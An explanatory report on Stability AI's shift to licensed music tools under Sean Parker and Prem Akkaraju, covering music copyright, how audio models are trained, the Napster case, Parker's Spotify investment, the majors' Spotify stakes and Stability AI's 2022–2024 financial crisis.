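# Stability AI's rebuilding around licensed music under Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju

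## The plan in brief and the terms needed to follow it

Stability AI is an artificial intelligence company that began in London in 2019 and now works from Los Angeles. It is best known for Stable Diffusion, a model released in August 2022 that makes pictures from written descriptions. Sean Parker, the executive chairman, and Prem Akkaraju, the chief executive, have run the company since June 2024. Parker co-founded the file-sharing service Napster, was Facebook's first president and invested early in Spotify, according to Complete Music Update's *Stability AI raises new finance, appoints Sean Parker as Chair* (2024). Akkaraju used to run the visual effects company Weta Digital. They now say that Stability AI will supply AI tools to music professionals. Parker presents it as a future leading toolmaker for them, according to *Stability AI se relance dans la musique avec Sean Parker aux manettes*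 (2026), an October article on the French news site 24matins. Cheng's *Stability AI CEO* (2026) reports that Akkaraju went further at a Los Angeles conference on 29 September 2026, predicting that within a year the company's tools would be essential to making all music.

The company has also raised $76 million by selling shares, according to its 25 August announcement (Stability AI, 2026). The buyers included the three largest music companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music Group and Warner Music Group ("the majors" from here on). The games publisher Electronic Arts also bought shares, as did the chipmaker AMD's investment arm, several investment firms, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Parker. The announcement doesn't break down how much each buyer paid, so it shows only that the majors together paid less than $76 million.

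Parker describes his Napster-era self as an "outlaw renegade" in The Information's *Sean Parker Spreads the Gospel of AI Music*. This time, 24matins reported, he promises to work within the rules. What those rules require depends on the fact that a recorded song usually carries two copyrights.

### Two copyrights in one song

Aretha Franklin's version of "Rolling in the Deep" contains two works. One is the composition (a "musical work" in US law), which is the melody and words that Adele and Paul Epworth wrote. The other is the sound recording, which is the sounds that Franklin and her musicians made in the studio. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright* describes the two as "commonly owned and licensed separately".

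A composition's authors are normally its composer and lyricist, while a recording's author is the performer, the producer who captures and shapes the sound, or both, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*. A company can also own a recording from the start if it is a "work made for hire", a category that the Office's *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid* includes in its definition of a sound recording.

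Control then tends to pass to music publishers and record labels. Songwriters usually have a publisher manage their compositions, and the publisher often takes part of the copyright in return. The recording, known as the "master", belongs to the artist and, typically, the artist's label. Soundcharts, a music data company, describes this as the usual arrangement and adds that the industry treats songwriter and recording artist as separate parties even when they are the same person.

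Franklin did not need Adele and Epworth's permission to sing their song. In the United States, the owner of a composition controls its first recording, but after that others may record their own versions if they pay, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Circular 50*. Lawyers call this a compulsory licence because the owner cannot refuse it. Franklin acquired no copyright in the song, and Adele and Epworth acquired none in her performance.

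Now suppose an AI company wants to train a music model on Franklin's recording. To do that it has to copy the file, and the file contains both works at once. The company would need permission from:

- whoever owns the recording, most likely a record company;
- whoever controls Adele's share of the composition, most likely her publisher;
- whoever controls Epworth's share, quite possibly a different publisher.

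The estate of Franklin, who died in 2018, is not on the list. It would be if she had kept ownership of the recording, or if her contract required the label to ask before licensing it for a new purpose. A performer who has neither ownership nor such a contract has no veto, no matter how recognisable their voice is.

The compulsory licence is for people who make new recordings of a song, and it does not give the AI company or anyone else the right to copy Franklin's recording. The company may still need permission even if it uses only a short extract. The U.S. Copyright Office warns musicians that there is no fixed amount of music they may safely take, and that trying and failing to reach an owner does not count as permission.

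The list above applies only if the company needs permission to train on music. Many AI companies argue that they do not need it, because fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission, covers the training of models. If they are wrong, a company that has trained on a million recordings may be liable to the rights holders of each one. A company can avoid that risk by using licensed data, which is training data used with the consent of whoever controls the rights.

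Each major owns record labels and a music publisher, so a report that a major has "licensed its music" could refer to recordings, compositions or both. The difference matters because many recordings on one major's labels are of songs that a rival's publisher controls in whole or in part. Even if a label licenses every recording it owns, the AI company may still lack permission to use many of the songs. Licensing is simplest with a musician who wrote and played everything and kept the rights, because that person can give both permissions.

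### What a model learns from recordings

A generative audio model is a program that produces new sound, usually in response to a written request (a "prompt"). Its training data consists of recordings paired with descriptions, such as "slow blues, electric piano, 70 beats per minute". Music generators learn patterns in melody, harmony and rhythm from large collections of recordings and use those patterns to make new audio (Hasnath, 2026, *AI is splitting the music world*).

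Here, "learn" means only that training adjusts the model's weights, a very large number of values that start out close to random. During training, the model tries to produce audio that fits a description. Stable Audio, Stability AI's family of music models, does this by removing noise from a compressed version of the sound. A formula measures how far the attempt is from the real recording, and the training software adjusts the weights so that the next attempt comes out a little closer. This process repeats an enormous number of times. The weights come to reflect patterns that nobody entered as rules, such as that a blues often runs for twelve bars or that the snare drum in a rock song tends to land on the second and fourth beats, because attempts that follow these patterns come closer to the real recordings.

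The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and does not store recordings the way a hard drive does. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training material, particularly passages that appeared many times, which is one reason rights holders are wary of them. There is no simple way to remove one recording from a model, because its influence is spread across the weights along with that of everything else. The only sure way is to retrain the model without that recording. An owner who wants a say therefore needs it before training starts.

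Stability AI describes its current music models, Stable Audio 3.0, as "trained on fully licensed data". "Fully licensed" refers only to permission to use the music, not to whose music it was or how good it was. A model trained entirely on licensed background music for advertisements would fit the description, even if its training data included no hit records.

Stability AI also calls the models "open-weight". A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the model, so other people can download it, run it on their own computers and train it further on their own recordings. The company doesn't have to publish the training data, which may be licensed or unlicensed. It can also keep some of its models closed. Three of the Stable Audio 3.0 models have open weights, while the largest is a paid product, according to Developments Today's *Stability AI pushes music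 generation into longer formats*.

Open weights complicate a record company's decision about whether to license its music, because a licence can expire after three years but nobody can recall the copies of the weights on thousands of strangers' computers. A label might reasonably allow training for a model that stays on the AI company's own servers but refuse it for one that anybody can download.

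### Where musicians would use it

Musicians now make most recorded music in a digital audio workstation, or DAW, which is software for recording, editing and mixing. Pro Tools, Logic Pro and Ableton Live are well-known examples. A DAW shows a song as a stack of horizontal tracks along a timeline, with perhaps one track for the lead vocal, one for the bass and eight for the drums. The producer can move, cut, retune or mute any track without changing the rest.

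A plugin is a program that runs inside the DAW. Some plugins are instruments, such as a software piano, and others change existing sound, such as by adding the echo of a concert hall. Stability AI offers Stable Audio 3.0 both as a DAW plugin and on a website. The Next Web, in *Stability AI raises $76mn from Universal, Warner, Sony Music and EA* (2026), argued that the plugin is more important than it may seem because it puts the model inside software that producers already use.

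With a well-made plugin, somebody who needs eight bars of shaker for a chorus can stay in the project and try again until something fits. With a website, they would have to download the result and import it into the DAW, and might only then discover that it runs slightly faster than the song. The plan as 24matins described it leans towards making parts for a song in progress. The tools already generate either whole instrumental pieces or short clips from written instructions, and a coming update is meant to let a user hum a melody or beatbox a drum pattern to guide the output. That is more useful to a professional with a half-finished song than generating a complete one.

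### Shares, partnerships and licences

A music company can have three kinds of relationship with an AI company, which news reports tend not to distinguish. It can hold equity, which is part ownership. It can enter a partnership, which is an agreement to develop products together. It can also grant a catalogue licence, which is permission to use its recordings or songs for a stated purpose, such as training a model.

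Suppose that a small fictional label, Larkfield Records, pays $1 million for 2 per cent of a fictional AI company, Tonehouse. Larkfield now profits if Tonehouse does well, and Tonehouse has $1 million to spend on engineers and computers. But the investment does not give Tonehouse the right to copy any of Larkfield's 3,000 recordings. If Tonehouse used them to train a model without a licence, Larkfield could sue, even though it is a shareholder.

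Instead of buying shares, Larkfield could have lent Tonehouse two producers for a year to test a plugin and report its faults. That would be a partnership, and the model might improve a good deal without training on any of Larkfield's catalogue. Larkfield could also have done neither and licensed the 3,000 recordings for training, for three years at an annual fee. Only the license would give Tonehouse new music to train on, and Tonehouse would still need the publishers' permission to use the songs.

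Among the majors, Sony comes closest to the first version of Larkfield. It owns shares in Stability AI but has no announced partnership comparable to Universal's or Warner's, as The Next Web pointed out. Universal and Warner were partners of Stability AI before they were shareholders. Music Business Worldwide dates Universal's alliance to October 2025 and Warner's to November 2025, and Stability AI described the Universal alliance as one to "co-develop" professional music creation tools. Suno, a different AI company that generates songs from prompts, is a clearer example of a catalogue licence in use. It is now training on licensed music under its deal with Warner, as Boisvert (2026) reported in September in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*.

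Contracts can combine these relationships. Tech.eu's *Stability AI raises $76M, with Warner and Sony investing* describes the earlier deals with Warner and Electronic Arts as agreements to build new models using the two companies' catalogues and intellectual property. If that is accurate, Warner's partnership must include some permission to use its music, but the description is too short to show whether the permission covers recordings, compositions or both, or which artists it includes.

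Other reports go further than the company's announcement. Kitson (2026), in *Sony, Universal and Warner invest in Stability AI*, wrote that the three majors were "leading" the $76 million round, but the announcement names no lead investor. 24matins wrote that the majors had also granted licences to train on their catalogues as part of the deal, which the announcement does not mention. 24matins may still be right, since companies do sign licences without publicising them. But Stability AI promotes itself on its use of licensed data and would have had good reason to announce licences from all three majors, so the omission counts somewhat against the claim.

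A label's investment in an AI company does not give the company a licence to the label's music, but it may well make one more likely. A label that owns part of the company has a motive to help it, and Akkaraju said in the announcement that his investors bring a "direct connection to artists" along with their capital. The investment cannot explain the existing models, however, because Stable Audio 3.0 came out in May 2026, three months before Stability AI announced that the majors had bought shares.

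## Napster and Spotify: Sean Parker and the record companies, 1999 to 2018

Sean Parker's dealings with the record companies began in June 1999, when he and Shawn Fanning released Napster, a free program for finding and copying music over the internet. The two had met online as teenagers. Fanning wrote the software, and Parker, who was 19, raised the first $50,000. Within a year Napster had tens of millions of users and was fighting a lawsuit from eighteen record companies.

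### How Napster worked

By 1999 anybody with a computer could copy a CD onto it as MP3s, which are compressed files small enough to send over the internet. It was harder to find a stranger who had a particular song, and Napster made that part easy. The appeals court opinion that decided the company's fate, the Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), describes the process in detail. Suppose that Dan in Texas has a song that Maria in Ohio wants:

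1. Dan puts his MP3s in a folder for sharing and logs in. Napster's software on his computer sends the names of the files to Napster's servers, while the music stays on his hard drive.
2. The servers add the names to an index of all the files that logged-in users are offering. When Dan logs out, his files drop off the index.
3. Maria types in a title or an artist. A Napster server looks for those words in the index and sends her a list of matching file names.
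4. She picks Dan's copy, and the server sends her computer the internet address of his.
5. Her computer copies the song directly from Dan's, and she keeps it for good.

Songs never passed through Napster's servers, so the company could say that it had never copied or sent anyone's music. But users could not have found each other's songs without the index, which Napster owned and ran. Its staff could search the index by song title as easily as users could, and they could block any user. The outcome of the record companies' lawsuit depended largely on these facts.

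### A&M Records v. Napster

A&M Records and seventeen other record companies sued Napster on 6 December 1999, according to the opinion of Patel, the federal trial judge. In July 2000 she ordered Napster to stop helping its users copy the companies' music without permission. This was a preliminary injunction, an order made before trial, so on appeal the Ninth Circuit considered only whether the companies were likely to win. It ruled on 12 February 2001 that they were.

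Napster could be liable for its users' copying only if the users were breaking the law themselves, and the court found that they were. People who offered songs infringed the right to distribute them, and people who downloaded songs infringed the right to reproduce them. Patel had found that up to 87 per cent of the files on Napster might be under copyright, and that the companies suing might own or administer more than 70 per cent.

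Napster replied that its users were protected by fair use, which US judges assess by weighing four factors. The court found that all four weighed against Napster. Turning a CD track into an MP3 adds nothing new to the music, and users were getting for free what they would ordinarily have to buy, which the court counted as commercial use even though no money changed hands. Songs are creative works, which get stronger protection than factual ones, and users copied them whole. The copying also hurt the market by cutting CD sales among college students and making it harder for record companies to start selling downloads.

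An expert for Napster had concluded that file sharing sold more CDs than it displaced. Patel gave the expert's report little weight because he had barely supervised the survey behind it. The Ninth Circuit held that even a rise in CD sales would not have entitled Napster to take over the download market. It also rejected the argument that many users were only sampling music before buying it, since they ended up with full and permanent copies. Some users downloaded songs they already owned on CD, but by listing those songs on Napster they made them available to millions of other people. These rulings do not settle whether training an AI model is fair use, because Napster's users got the song itself.

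The court considered two ways in which a company can be liable for what its users do. The first, contributory infringement, requires that the company knows about the infringement and materially contributes to it. Napster relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision about Sony's video recorders, in which the Court refused to hold a manufacturer liable merely because customers could use its machines to copy television programmes illegally. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the same protection covered file-sharing technology in general, and criticised Patel for ignoring how people might use Napster in the future.

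But Napster had much more specific knowledge of infringement than a manufacturer of video recorders. The record industry's trade association had sent it a list of more than 12,000 infringing files, and some of the songs were still available afterwards. Patel had also relied on a document in which Parker wrote that the company needed to stay ignorant of its users' real names and internet addresses "since they are exchanging pirated music".

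The second way is vicarious infringement, which applies when a company has the power to supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. The Ninth Circuit relied on an earlier case about a flea market where traders sold counterfeit recordings. The market's operator could throw the traders out and made money from the crowds they drew. Napster likewise reserved the right to close any account, and its future income depended on attracting more users with more music. The court treated the index as Napster's "premises", the part of the system it had a duty to patrol. The video recorder decision was no defence to this claim.

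If users' computers had searched one another directly, with no central index, Napster would have found it much harder to look up or block infringing songs, and the record companies would have had a weaker case on both claims. Later file-sharing programs such as Grokster had no central index, but in 2005 the Supreme Court held that a company could also be liable for encouraging people to infringe. The Court narrowed contributory infringement in March 2026, when it held in *Cox v. Sony* that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, shown either by encouraging them to infringe or by tailoring the service to that purpose.

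### The shutdown and the licences Napster never got

Napster tried to become a licensed service. In October 2000 it allied with Bertelsmann, the German media group that owned BMG, one of the record companies suing Napster. Bertelsmann lent it money to build a paid version. On 20 February 2001, eight days after the appeals ruling, Napster offered the record companies $1 billion over five years, and they turned it down.

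Napster had already tried to get permission through the courts. Its lawyers argued that the record companies had implicitly licensed the copying by encouraging the spread of MP3s, but the companies' trade association had told Napster that it objected. The lawyers also asked the court to order a royalty instead of the injunction, so that Napster could pay and keep operating. The Ninth Circuit refused, calling this an "easy out".

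The ruling largely explains why the $1 billion offer failed. The record companies could now have Napster's free service shut down without selling it anything, and they had already spent heavily on plans to sell downloads themselves. They had little reason to give Napster permission to use their music after it had already built its audience on it.

The Ninth Circuit narrowed the injunction. Napster was liable for contributory infringement only if it knew of specific infringing files, so the record companies had to identify their songs, but Napster also had to police its own index. That was difficult because users named the files themselves, and a misspelt title could slip past a filter. In *Reconciling Napster with the Sony Decision and Recent Amendments to Copyright Law*, Greene dates the end of unlimited free music to March 2001. Napster shut down that July and filed for bankruptcy in June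 2002. The software company Roxio bought Napster's name and technology for $5.3 million. After several more sales, the company now called Napster is an AI business under different management. In *I'm the Napster CEO and I agree with Pinterest* (2026), its chief executive, Acunto, criticizes AI companies that take creative work without paying.

Parker had left Napster before the appeals ruling. People often attribute his departure to his written remarks about piracy, which had become evidence against the company. That is plausible, but the court opinion mentions the remarks without discussing why he left.

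### Parker at Spotify

After Napster, Parker worked on the online address book Plaxo and then at Facebook. In 2006 he became a partner at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm. In 2009 he emailed Daniel Ek, a founder of Spotify, a Swedish service for streaming licensed music. In the email's opening, published in The Next Web's *You have to see this email from Sean Parker in 2009* (2011), Parker praises the product and adds that Mark Zuckerberg likes it too.

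Parker invested in Spotify in February 2010. According to Hypebot's *Former Napster, Facebook Exec Sean Parker Invests $15 Million* (2010), company filings in Luxembourg, where Spotify's parent was registered, showed an investment of €11.6 million (about $15 million) for roughly 5 per cent of the company and a board seat. That valued Spotify at about €230 million. The Information says Parker invested while at Founders Fund, so it is unclear how much of the money was the firm's and how much was his own.

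Spotify was already running in Europe but had no licences for the United States. In *Q&A*, a *Fortune* interview, Parker told Leaf (2018) that getting them took two years. He described going to record companies' offices day after day, winning over their chief executives and everybody on their digital teams, and looking for ways to make them feel safe about signing. He also had to pitch to the board of a "massive French conglomerate", almost certainly Vivendi, which owned Universal at the time. Spotify opened in the United States in July 2011.

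Parker stayed on Spotify's board for seven years. The Swedish news site Breakit found a record of his departure in the Luxembourg register in 2017, as the company was preparing to go public.

### The majors' shares in Spotify

Spotify is the closest precedent for record companies owning part of a technology company that depends on their music. The record companies acquired their shares before Parker arrived. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly how many shares the major labels and Merlin bought*, a December 2008 filing shows that the four majors of the time and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, paid a total of €8,804.40 for 18 per cent of Spotify. EMI, then the fourth major, held 2 per cent, which later passed to Universal.

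The record companies had paid two and a half cents a share. At the price Parker paid fourteen months later, 18 per cent of Spotify would have cost more than €41 million. The low price makes sense because, as Cooke (2018) writes in *Warner Music is no longer a Spotify shareholder*, record companies secured the shares as part of their original licensing deals. Stability AI, by contrast, announced no licences alongside the majors' investment.

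As Spotify sold more shares to new investors, the record companies' percentage stakes shrank. Warner's fell from 4 per cent to about 2 per cent by the time Spotify listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2018. Sony still had 5.7 per cent, because it had bought more shares along the way, according to Music Business Worldwide's sources.

| Company | Share of Spotify in 2008 | Shares sold | Artists' part |
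|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 6% (as Sony BMG) | Half its holding in 2018, for $768 million | Paid in cash, whatever the artist's balance with the label |
| Warner | 4% | Its whole holding in 2018, for $504 million | $126 million credited to artists' accounts |
| Universal | 7%, counting EMI's 2% | Just under a sixth of its holding in the first half of 2026, for about $467 million | Promised on the same basis as Sony's, with no percentage stated |

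### What the artists received

The difference between Sony's cash and Warner's credit comes from how record companies pay musicians. A label usually gives an artist an advance and then keeps the artist's royalties until they have covered it. Until then, the artist is "unrecouped". If a singer has $60,000 still to recoup and her share of the Spotify money is $10,000, she gets a cheque for $10,000 under Sony's policy, while Warner's reduces her balance to $50,000 and gives her no cash. The credit means her royalties will start to reach her sooner, but only if her records eventually earn enough to cover the rest.

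A significant share of Warner's $126 million therefore stayed at Warner, as Music Business Worldwide's *Warner sells entire stake in Spotify, crediting artists with $126m* (2018) pointed out. Warner shared the money with the independent labels it distributes only where their contracts required it. Sony paid its distributed labels too. It based each payment on the recipient's revenue between 2008 and 2018, according to Music Week's *Warner Music Group letter reveals Spotify windfall terms for artists* (2018).

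Merlin, a non-profit, sold its whole holding in 2018 and distributed the money to its member labels. The Music Network noted that those labels would decide how to share it with their artists.

When Taylor Swift signed with Universal in November 2018, the company promised, at her request, that artists would receive part of any sale of its Spotify shares, regardless of their unrecouped balances. Universal then kept the shares for more than seven years. Music Business Worldwide estimated that they were worth roughly $1 billion in May 2018, and at the end of 2025 they were worth €3.2 billion. In March 2026 Universal's board approved the sale of half, with the company's own part of the proceeds going first towards buying back Universal shares, according to TheWrap's *Universal Music Group to Sell Half of Its Spotify Stake* (2026).

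By early August 2026, Universal had not said what percentage of this money artists would get or when it would pay them. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026) estimates that artists will get about $131 million from the sales in the first half of the year, assuming a 28 per cent share, which is implied by an outside investor's takeover proposal. Artists whom Universal dropped or whose careers ended after the 2008 deal have waited years for money from it.

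Some artists' representatives had a more basic complaint, that the shares had cost them royalties. Fortune (2015) reported that 19 Recordings, a label that represented Kelly Clarkson and other singers, had alleged in a lawsuit against Sony that the majors accepted below-market streaming rates because they owned part of Spotify.

If a label owns 6 per cent of a streaming service and passes a quarter of its streaming income to artists, accepting $100 less in royalties loses it $75 of its own money and adds only about $6 to the value of its shares. A small stake therefore gives it little reason to agree to lower rates. It has a much stronger reason to do so when it first signs the licence. If it can take $100 worth of shares in place of $100 in royalties, it keeps the whole $100 unless a contract or a promise obliges it to share. Artists have more reason to worry about what the label accepted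 for its music at the start than about its owning shares.

Sony's later negotiations with Spotify fit this reasoning fairly well. In 2017, while still a shareholder, Sony accepted lower royalties in return for Spotify limiting new albums to paying subscribers for the first two weeks, according to a *Financial Times* report that Fortune (2017) summarised. That restriction could be worth money to Sony as a record company. But Sony also stood to gain as a shareholder, because the deal cleared the way for Spotify's stock market listing, so the episode does not rule out a conflict of interest.

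### How much Parker changed

Parker's career can be told as a story of redemption, in which the man who helped people take music for free learns to work with its owners. Complete Music Update gave a practical version of this story when he joined Stability AI in 2024, saying that he knew from Napster how a legal fight with copyright owners can destroy a business, and from Spotify how a start-up can work with them.

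The documents support part of this. The court record shows that Parker knew Napster's users were exchanging pirated music. The Luxembourg filings show that a decade later he backed Spotify, a licensed service, and then sat on its board for seven years. Spotify got its American licences before it launched in the United States, whereas Napster built an audience first and offered to pay afterwards. The method had changed, at least in the companies Parker chose to work with.

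Parker's part in winning over the record companies is harder to establish, because the most detailed account is his own. He told Leaf that Spotify had a big team managing the relationships and that eventually he "didn't need to do anything". He also said that the record companies had become more open to new ideas because CD sales had collapsed and 99-cent downloads were not making up the loss.

The only evidence for Parker's motives is his own account. He told Leaf that he had never stopped thinking about the right way to sell music online, which may well be true. But after 2001 any investor could see what happened to a music service without licences, so Parker would have had the same reason to choose Spotify even if he regretted nothing about Napster.

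Spotify had signed its first deals with the major record companies by the time Parker invested, and Stability AI had already trained Stable Audio on licensed music when he became its chairman, so he did not introduce licensing at either company.

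## Stability AI's rise and near-collapse, 2020 to June 2024

Stability AI, which Parker joined in 2024, had made its name by giving away its best-known product. Companies House, the British company register, records that the company was incorporated on 4 November 2019. Emad Mostaque, who had worked at hedge funds and on cryptocurrency projects, founded it with Cyrus Hodes. It was little known until the summer of 2022.

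### Who made Stable Diffusion

Mostaque had never been an AI researcher, and the method behind Stable Diffusion came from outside his company. Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach had worked on it, under the name latent diffusion, in a research group at Heidelberg University. The method processes a compressed version of a picture, which takes far less computing than processing every pixel. Stable Audio uses the same approach for sound. By 2022 Esser was at Runway, a New York AI company, and Rombach was at LMU Munich. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits the two with leading the project. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from a collection assembled by the non-profit LAION.

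According to Semafor's *Stability AI is on shaky ground as it burns through cash* (2023), Mostaque approached the researchers while they were working on early versions of the model, offered to fund their open-source models and doctoral research, and recruited other collaborators. Stability AI trained the model in about a month on a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Semafor reported that the company had committed $75 million to AWS and that Mostaque had guaranteed the commitment with his own wealth.

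The collaborators soon disagreed about who controlled the result. Stability AI had paid for much of the work but could not stop a partner from releasing the next version. In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a discussion thread on the site, julien-c told users that Stability AI had called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked for the model's removal. Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that nobody had breached any rights, and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew the request.

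### Why a free model was hard to sell

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022. Anyone could download the weights, a file of a few gigabytes, and run them on a home computer with a good graphics card. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* explains that the licence also allowed commercial use. By October the company was reporting that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Stability AI raises $101M in new funding* (2022).

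The company's own way of making money from the model was DreamStudio, a website where people could use it without installing anything. Cartoon Brew reported that DreamStudio had more than a million registered users by October, though not all of them necessarily paid. On the day of the release, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that he could use DreamStudio for free and could not tell how billing was supposed to work.

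A designer who needs 1,000 pictures for a catalogue can run Stability AI's model on her own computer for the cost of the electricity, or use one of the other websites that run it. Those websites pay for the chips that generate her pictures, but they paid nothing to develop the model. Stability AI has the same running costs, plus its researchers' salaries and the bill for training. If it charges enough to cover all of this, she can get the same pictures for less elsewhere, but if it matches the lower price, it has nothing left to pay for the next model.

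Companies have made fortunes from free software. Semafor gave the example of Red Hat, which built a business around the free operating system Linux and sold itself to IBM for more than $30 billion, but noted that Red Hat never had to pay for supercomputers. A bank or government agency could customise an open model like Stability AI's and run it on its own machines, without sending confidential data to anybody else, and might pay for help in doing so. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*, which summarises a March 2024 Forbes investigation, reports that Stability AI's negotiations with Samsung, Snap and Canva came to nothing.

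### The 2022 funding round

Stability AI attracted investors before it had revenue. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*, reconstructed the deal from interviews and company documents. About ten days after the first test version appeared in August, a member of the investment team at Coatue, a New York hedge fund, emailed Mostaque. Within another ten days, Mostaque told an associate that he had an offer. Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. The venture capital firm Lightspeed then joined, and the round closed on 19 September at $101 million and a valuation of $1 billion. Smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million weeks earlier.

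At that price the new investors got roughly a tenth of the company. They had more than a month to examine it, and Mathews and Garfinkle report that the investors checked its revenue figures and AWS contract and spoke to customers. So they knew about the computing costs and were betting that income would catch up.

A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that Stability AI had fallen behind on its AWS payments and caught up only when its $101 million funding round closed. Semafor reported that another large AWS bill arrived almost immediately. By April 2023 the company had spent a significant part of the $101 million and was trying to raise more at a valuation of $4 billion. It met several investment firms, but that round never happened.

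Competitors had also caught up. Midjourney was improving its image generator quickly, and Adobe and OpenAI released new ones. Microsoft helped pay for OpenAI's computing, and Amazon and Google helped pay for Anthropic's, but Stability AI had no such partner.

### How fast the money went

These figures come from internal documents and unnamed people, because Stability AI did not publish its accounts at the time. Reporters at three outlets obtained them separately. Bloomberg's figures came first, in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023). Forbes saw internal forecasts, and The Information reported results for early 2024, which Khushi relayed for Reuters in *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports*.

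| Period | Revenue | Costs or loss | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1.2 million | Not given | A post by Mostaque, since deleted, reported by Bloomberg |
| All of 2023, as forecast that October | $11 million | Costs of $153 million | Forbes |
| February 2024, as forecast | $5.4 million | Costs of $8 million | Forbes |
| January to March 2024 | Under $5 million | Loss of more than $30 million | The Information |

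The 2023 forecast showed $99 million in spending on computing and $54 million on staff, against $11 million in revenue. The shortfall was $142 million, or about $390,000 a day. The same forecast showed less than $4 million in cash, which would have lasted about ten days at that rate if Stability AI had paid every bill on time.

The money lasted longer because Stability AI stopped paying some of its suppliers. The forecast showed that it had underpaid AWS by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million due for August, according to Data Center Dynamics, which summarised the Forbes report. It also owed Google $1 million and CoreWeave, another cloud company, $600,000. By May 2024, according to The Information, it owed cloud providers and others close to $100 million, about as much as it had raised in its 2022 round.

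The first quarter of 2024 was little better. Stability AI lost more than $30 million, or at least about $330,000 a day, on revenue of less than $5 million. Its costs were more than seven times its revenue.

These figures are not all consistent. Forbes's February forecast implies a loss of only $2.6 million for that month, and its revenue for the month is higher than The Information's for the whole quarter. The company may have missed the forecast, or the forecast may have left out some costs. Two people told Bergen and Metz that Stability AI was spending about $8 million a month around October 2023, while the forecast for the year averages nearly $13 million a month. Unpaid AWS bills could account for much of that gap if the lower figure counts only what the company paid. Whichever figures are right, revenue covered only a small part of costs in 2023.

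The chipmaker Intel provided some relief in October 2023. Bergen and Metz reported that it invested just under $50 million through a convertible note, a loan that can later turn into shares. Forbes later reported that only $20 million had arrived, and The Decoder's *Stability AI reportedly runs out of money and in negotiations to sell* added that most of it was computing power. This could reduce how much computing power Stability AI needed to rent, but the company could not use it to pay salaries or old bills.

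### Memberships and resold computing

In December 2023 Stability AI began charging for commercial use of its newer models, while personal use and research stayed free. A "professional" membership cost $20 a month and let a small business run the models on its own computers. The Decoder reported that members had to have less than $1 million in annual revenue, less than $1 million in institutional funding and fewer than a million active users. Businesses above these limits had to negotiate a price.

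Businesses could still download the weights, but they now needed a membership to use them commercially. Enforcing this would have been difficult, because Stability AI could not see what people did with a model on their own machines. The original Stable Diffusion also remained available for commercial use under its 2022 licence, which granted permanent rights. Customers would therefore pay only if the newer models were noticeably better or their lawyers wanted documented permission.

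Small memberships alone could not have closed the gap. To cover even the lower estimate of its spending, $8 million a month, Stability AI would have needed 400,000 members paying $20 a month, twice the number of developers it had counted in October 2022. It needed large customers, but it had failed to close deals with them.

In its October forecast, the company expected to earn $139 million in 2024 by reselling computing power it had rented, according to Data Center Dynamics. That would be about 98 per cent of its revenue, leaving roughly $3 million from everything else, including its models. Former employees told Forbes that the company presented the reselling as "managed services" although it didn't manage anything.

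### Mostaque and his critics

Co-founder Hodes sued Mostaque and Stability AI in July 2023. Fortune (2023) reported his allegation that Mostaque had persuaded him the company was essentially worthless and bought his 15 per cent stake for $100, the last of it three months before the $1 billion valuation. Stability AI denied the claim.

A month earlier, Forbes had accused Mostaque of exaggerating his qualifications, his company's partnerships and its part in creating Stable Diffusion. He published a rebuttal. Forbes had claimed that he did not have the Oxford master's degree he had mentioned. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reports his answer that he had missed his graduation ceremony, so technically held neither a bachelor's nor a master's, and that he had paid £60 to receive both by post. Forbes's point was that Oxford grants the MA to its graduates without further study,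 which his answer does not contradict.

The investors complained about money and management. Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on the board, had told the company by the end of January 2023 that it should hire a new chief executive, a source told Mathews and Garfinkle. Lightspeed later complained that recent financial figures did not match what it had heard before. Both firms gave up their places in the boardroom that autumn. Sources attributed Coatue's departure to a conflict of interest over Intel, since Coatue owned a large stake in Intel's rival AMD. On 24 October Coatue wrote to the company's leaders demanding that Mostaque resign and that they negotiate a sale.

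Coatue could not force Mostaque out. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that he held a majority of the votes and that there was no mechanism for removing him. But his voting control did not give Stability the money to pay AWS, and a public demand for his resignation made it harder to find new investors.

Stability AI had hired Rombach and other leading image researchers, but Forbes reported that the core team behind Stable Diffusion had resigned by March 2024. Ed Newton-Rex, the head of audio, had left in 2023 because he disagreed with the company's view that training on copyrighted work is fair use.

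Stability AI announced Mostaque's resignation late on Friday 22 March 2024. Its chief operating officer, Shan Shan Wong, and chief technology officer, Christian Laforte, took over as interim chief executives. Fortune (2024) reported that Mostaque wrote he was leaving to work on the concentration of power in AI. Forbes reported that he left only after the company's backers had united against him.

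Mostaque argued in his defence that his two-year-old company had built leading models in several media while rivals spent far more. He pointed out that OpenAI had had seven years, more than $1 billion and Microsoft's backing. Joseph Jacks, a smaller investor, told Mathews and Garfinkle that Coatue and Lightspeed had tried to throw a visionary out of his own company. Former employees said the business had no structure, and that London staff might be writing a marketing plan one day and doing something unrelated the next. Mostaque replied that it would have been "weird" for a research-heavy company to have a fixed business strategy so early.

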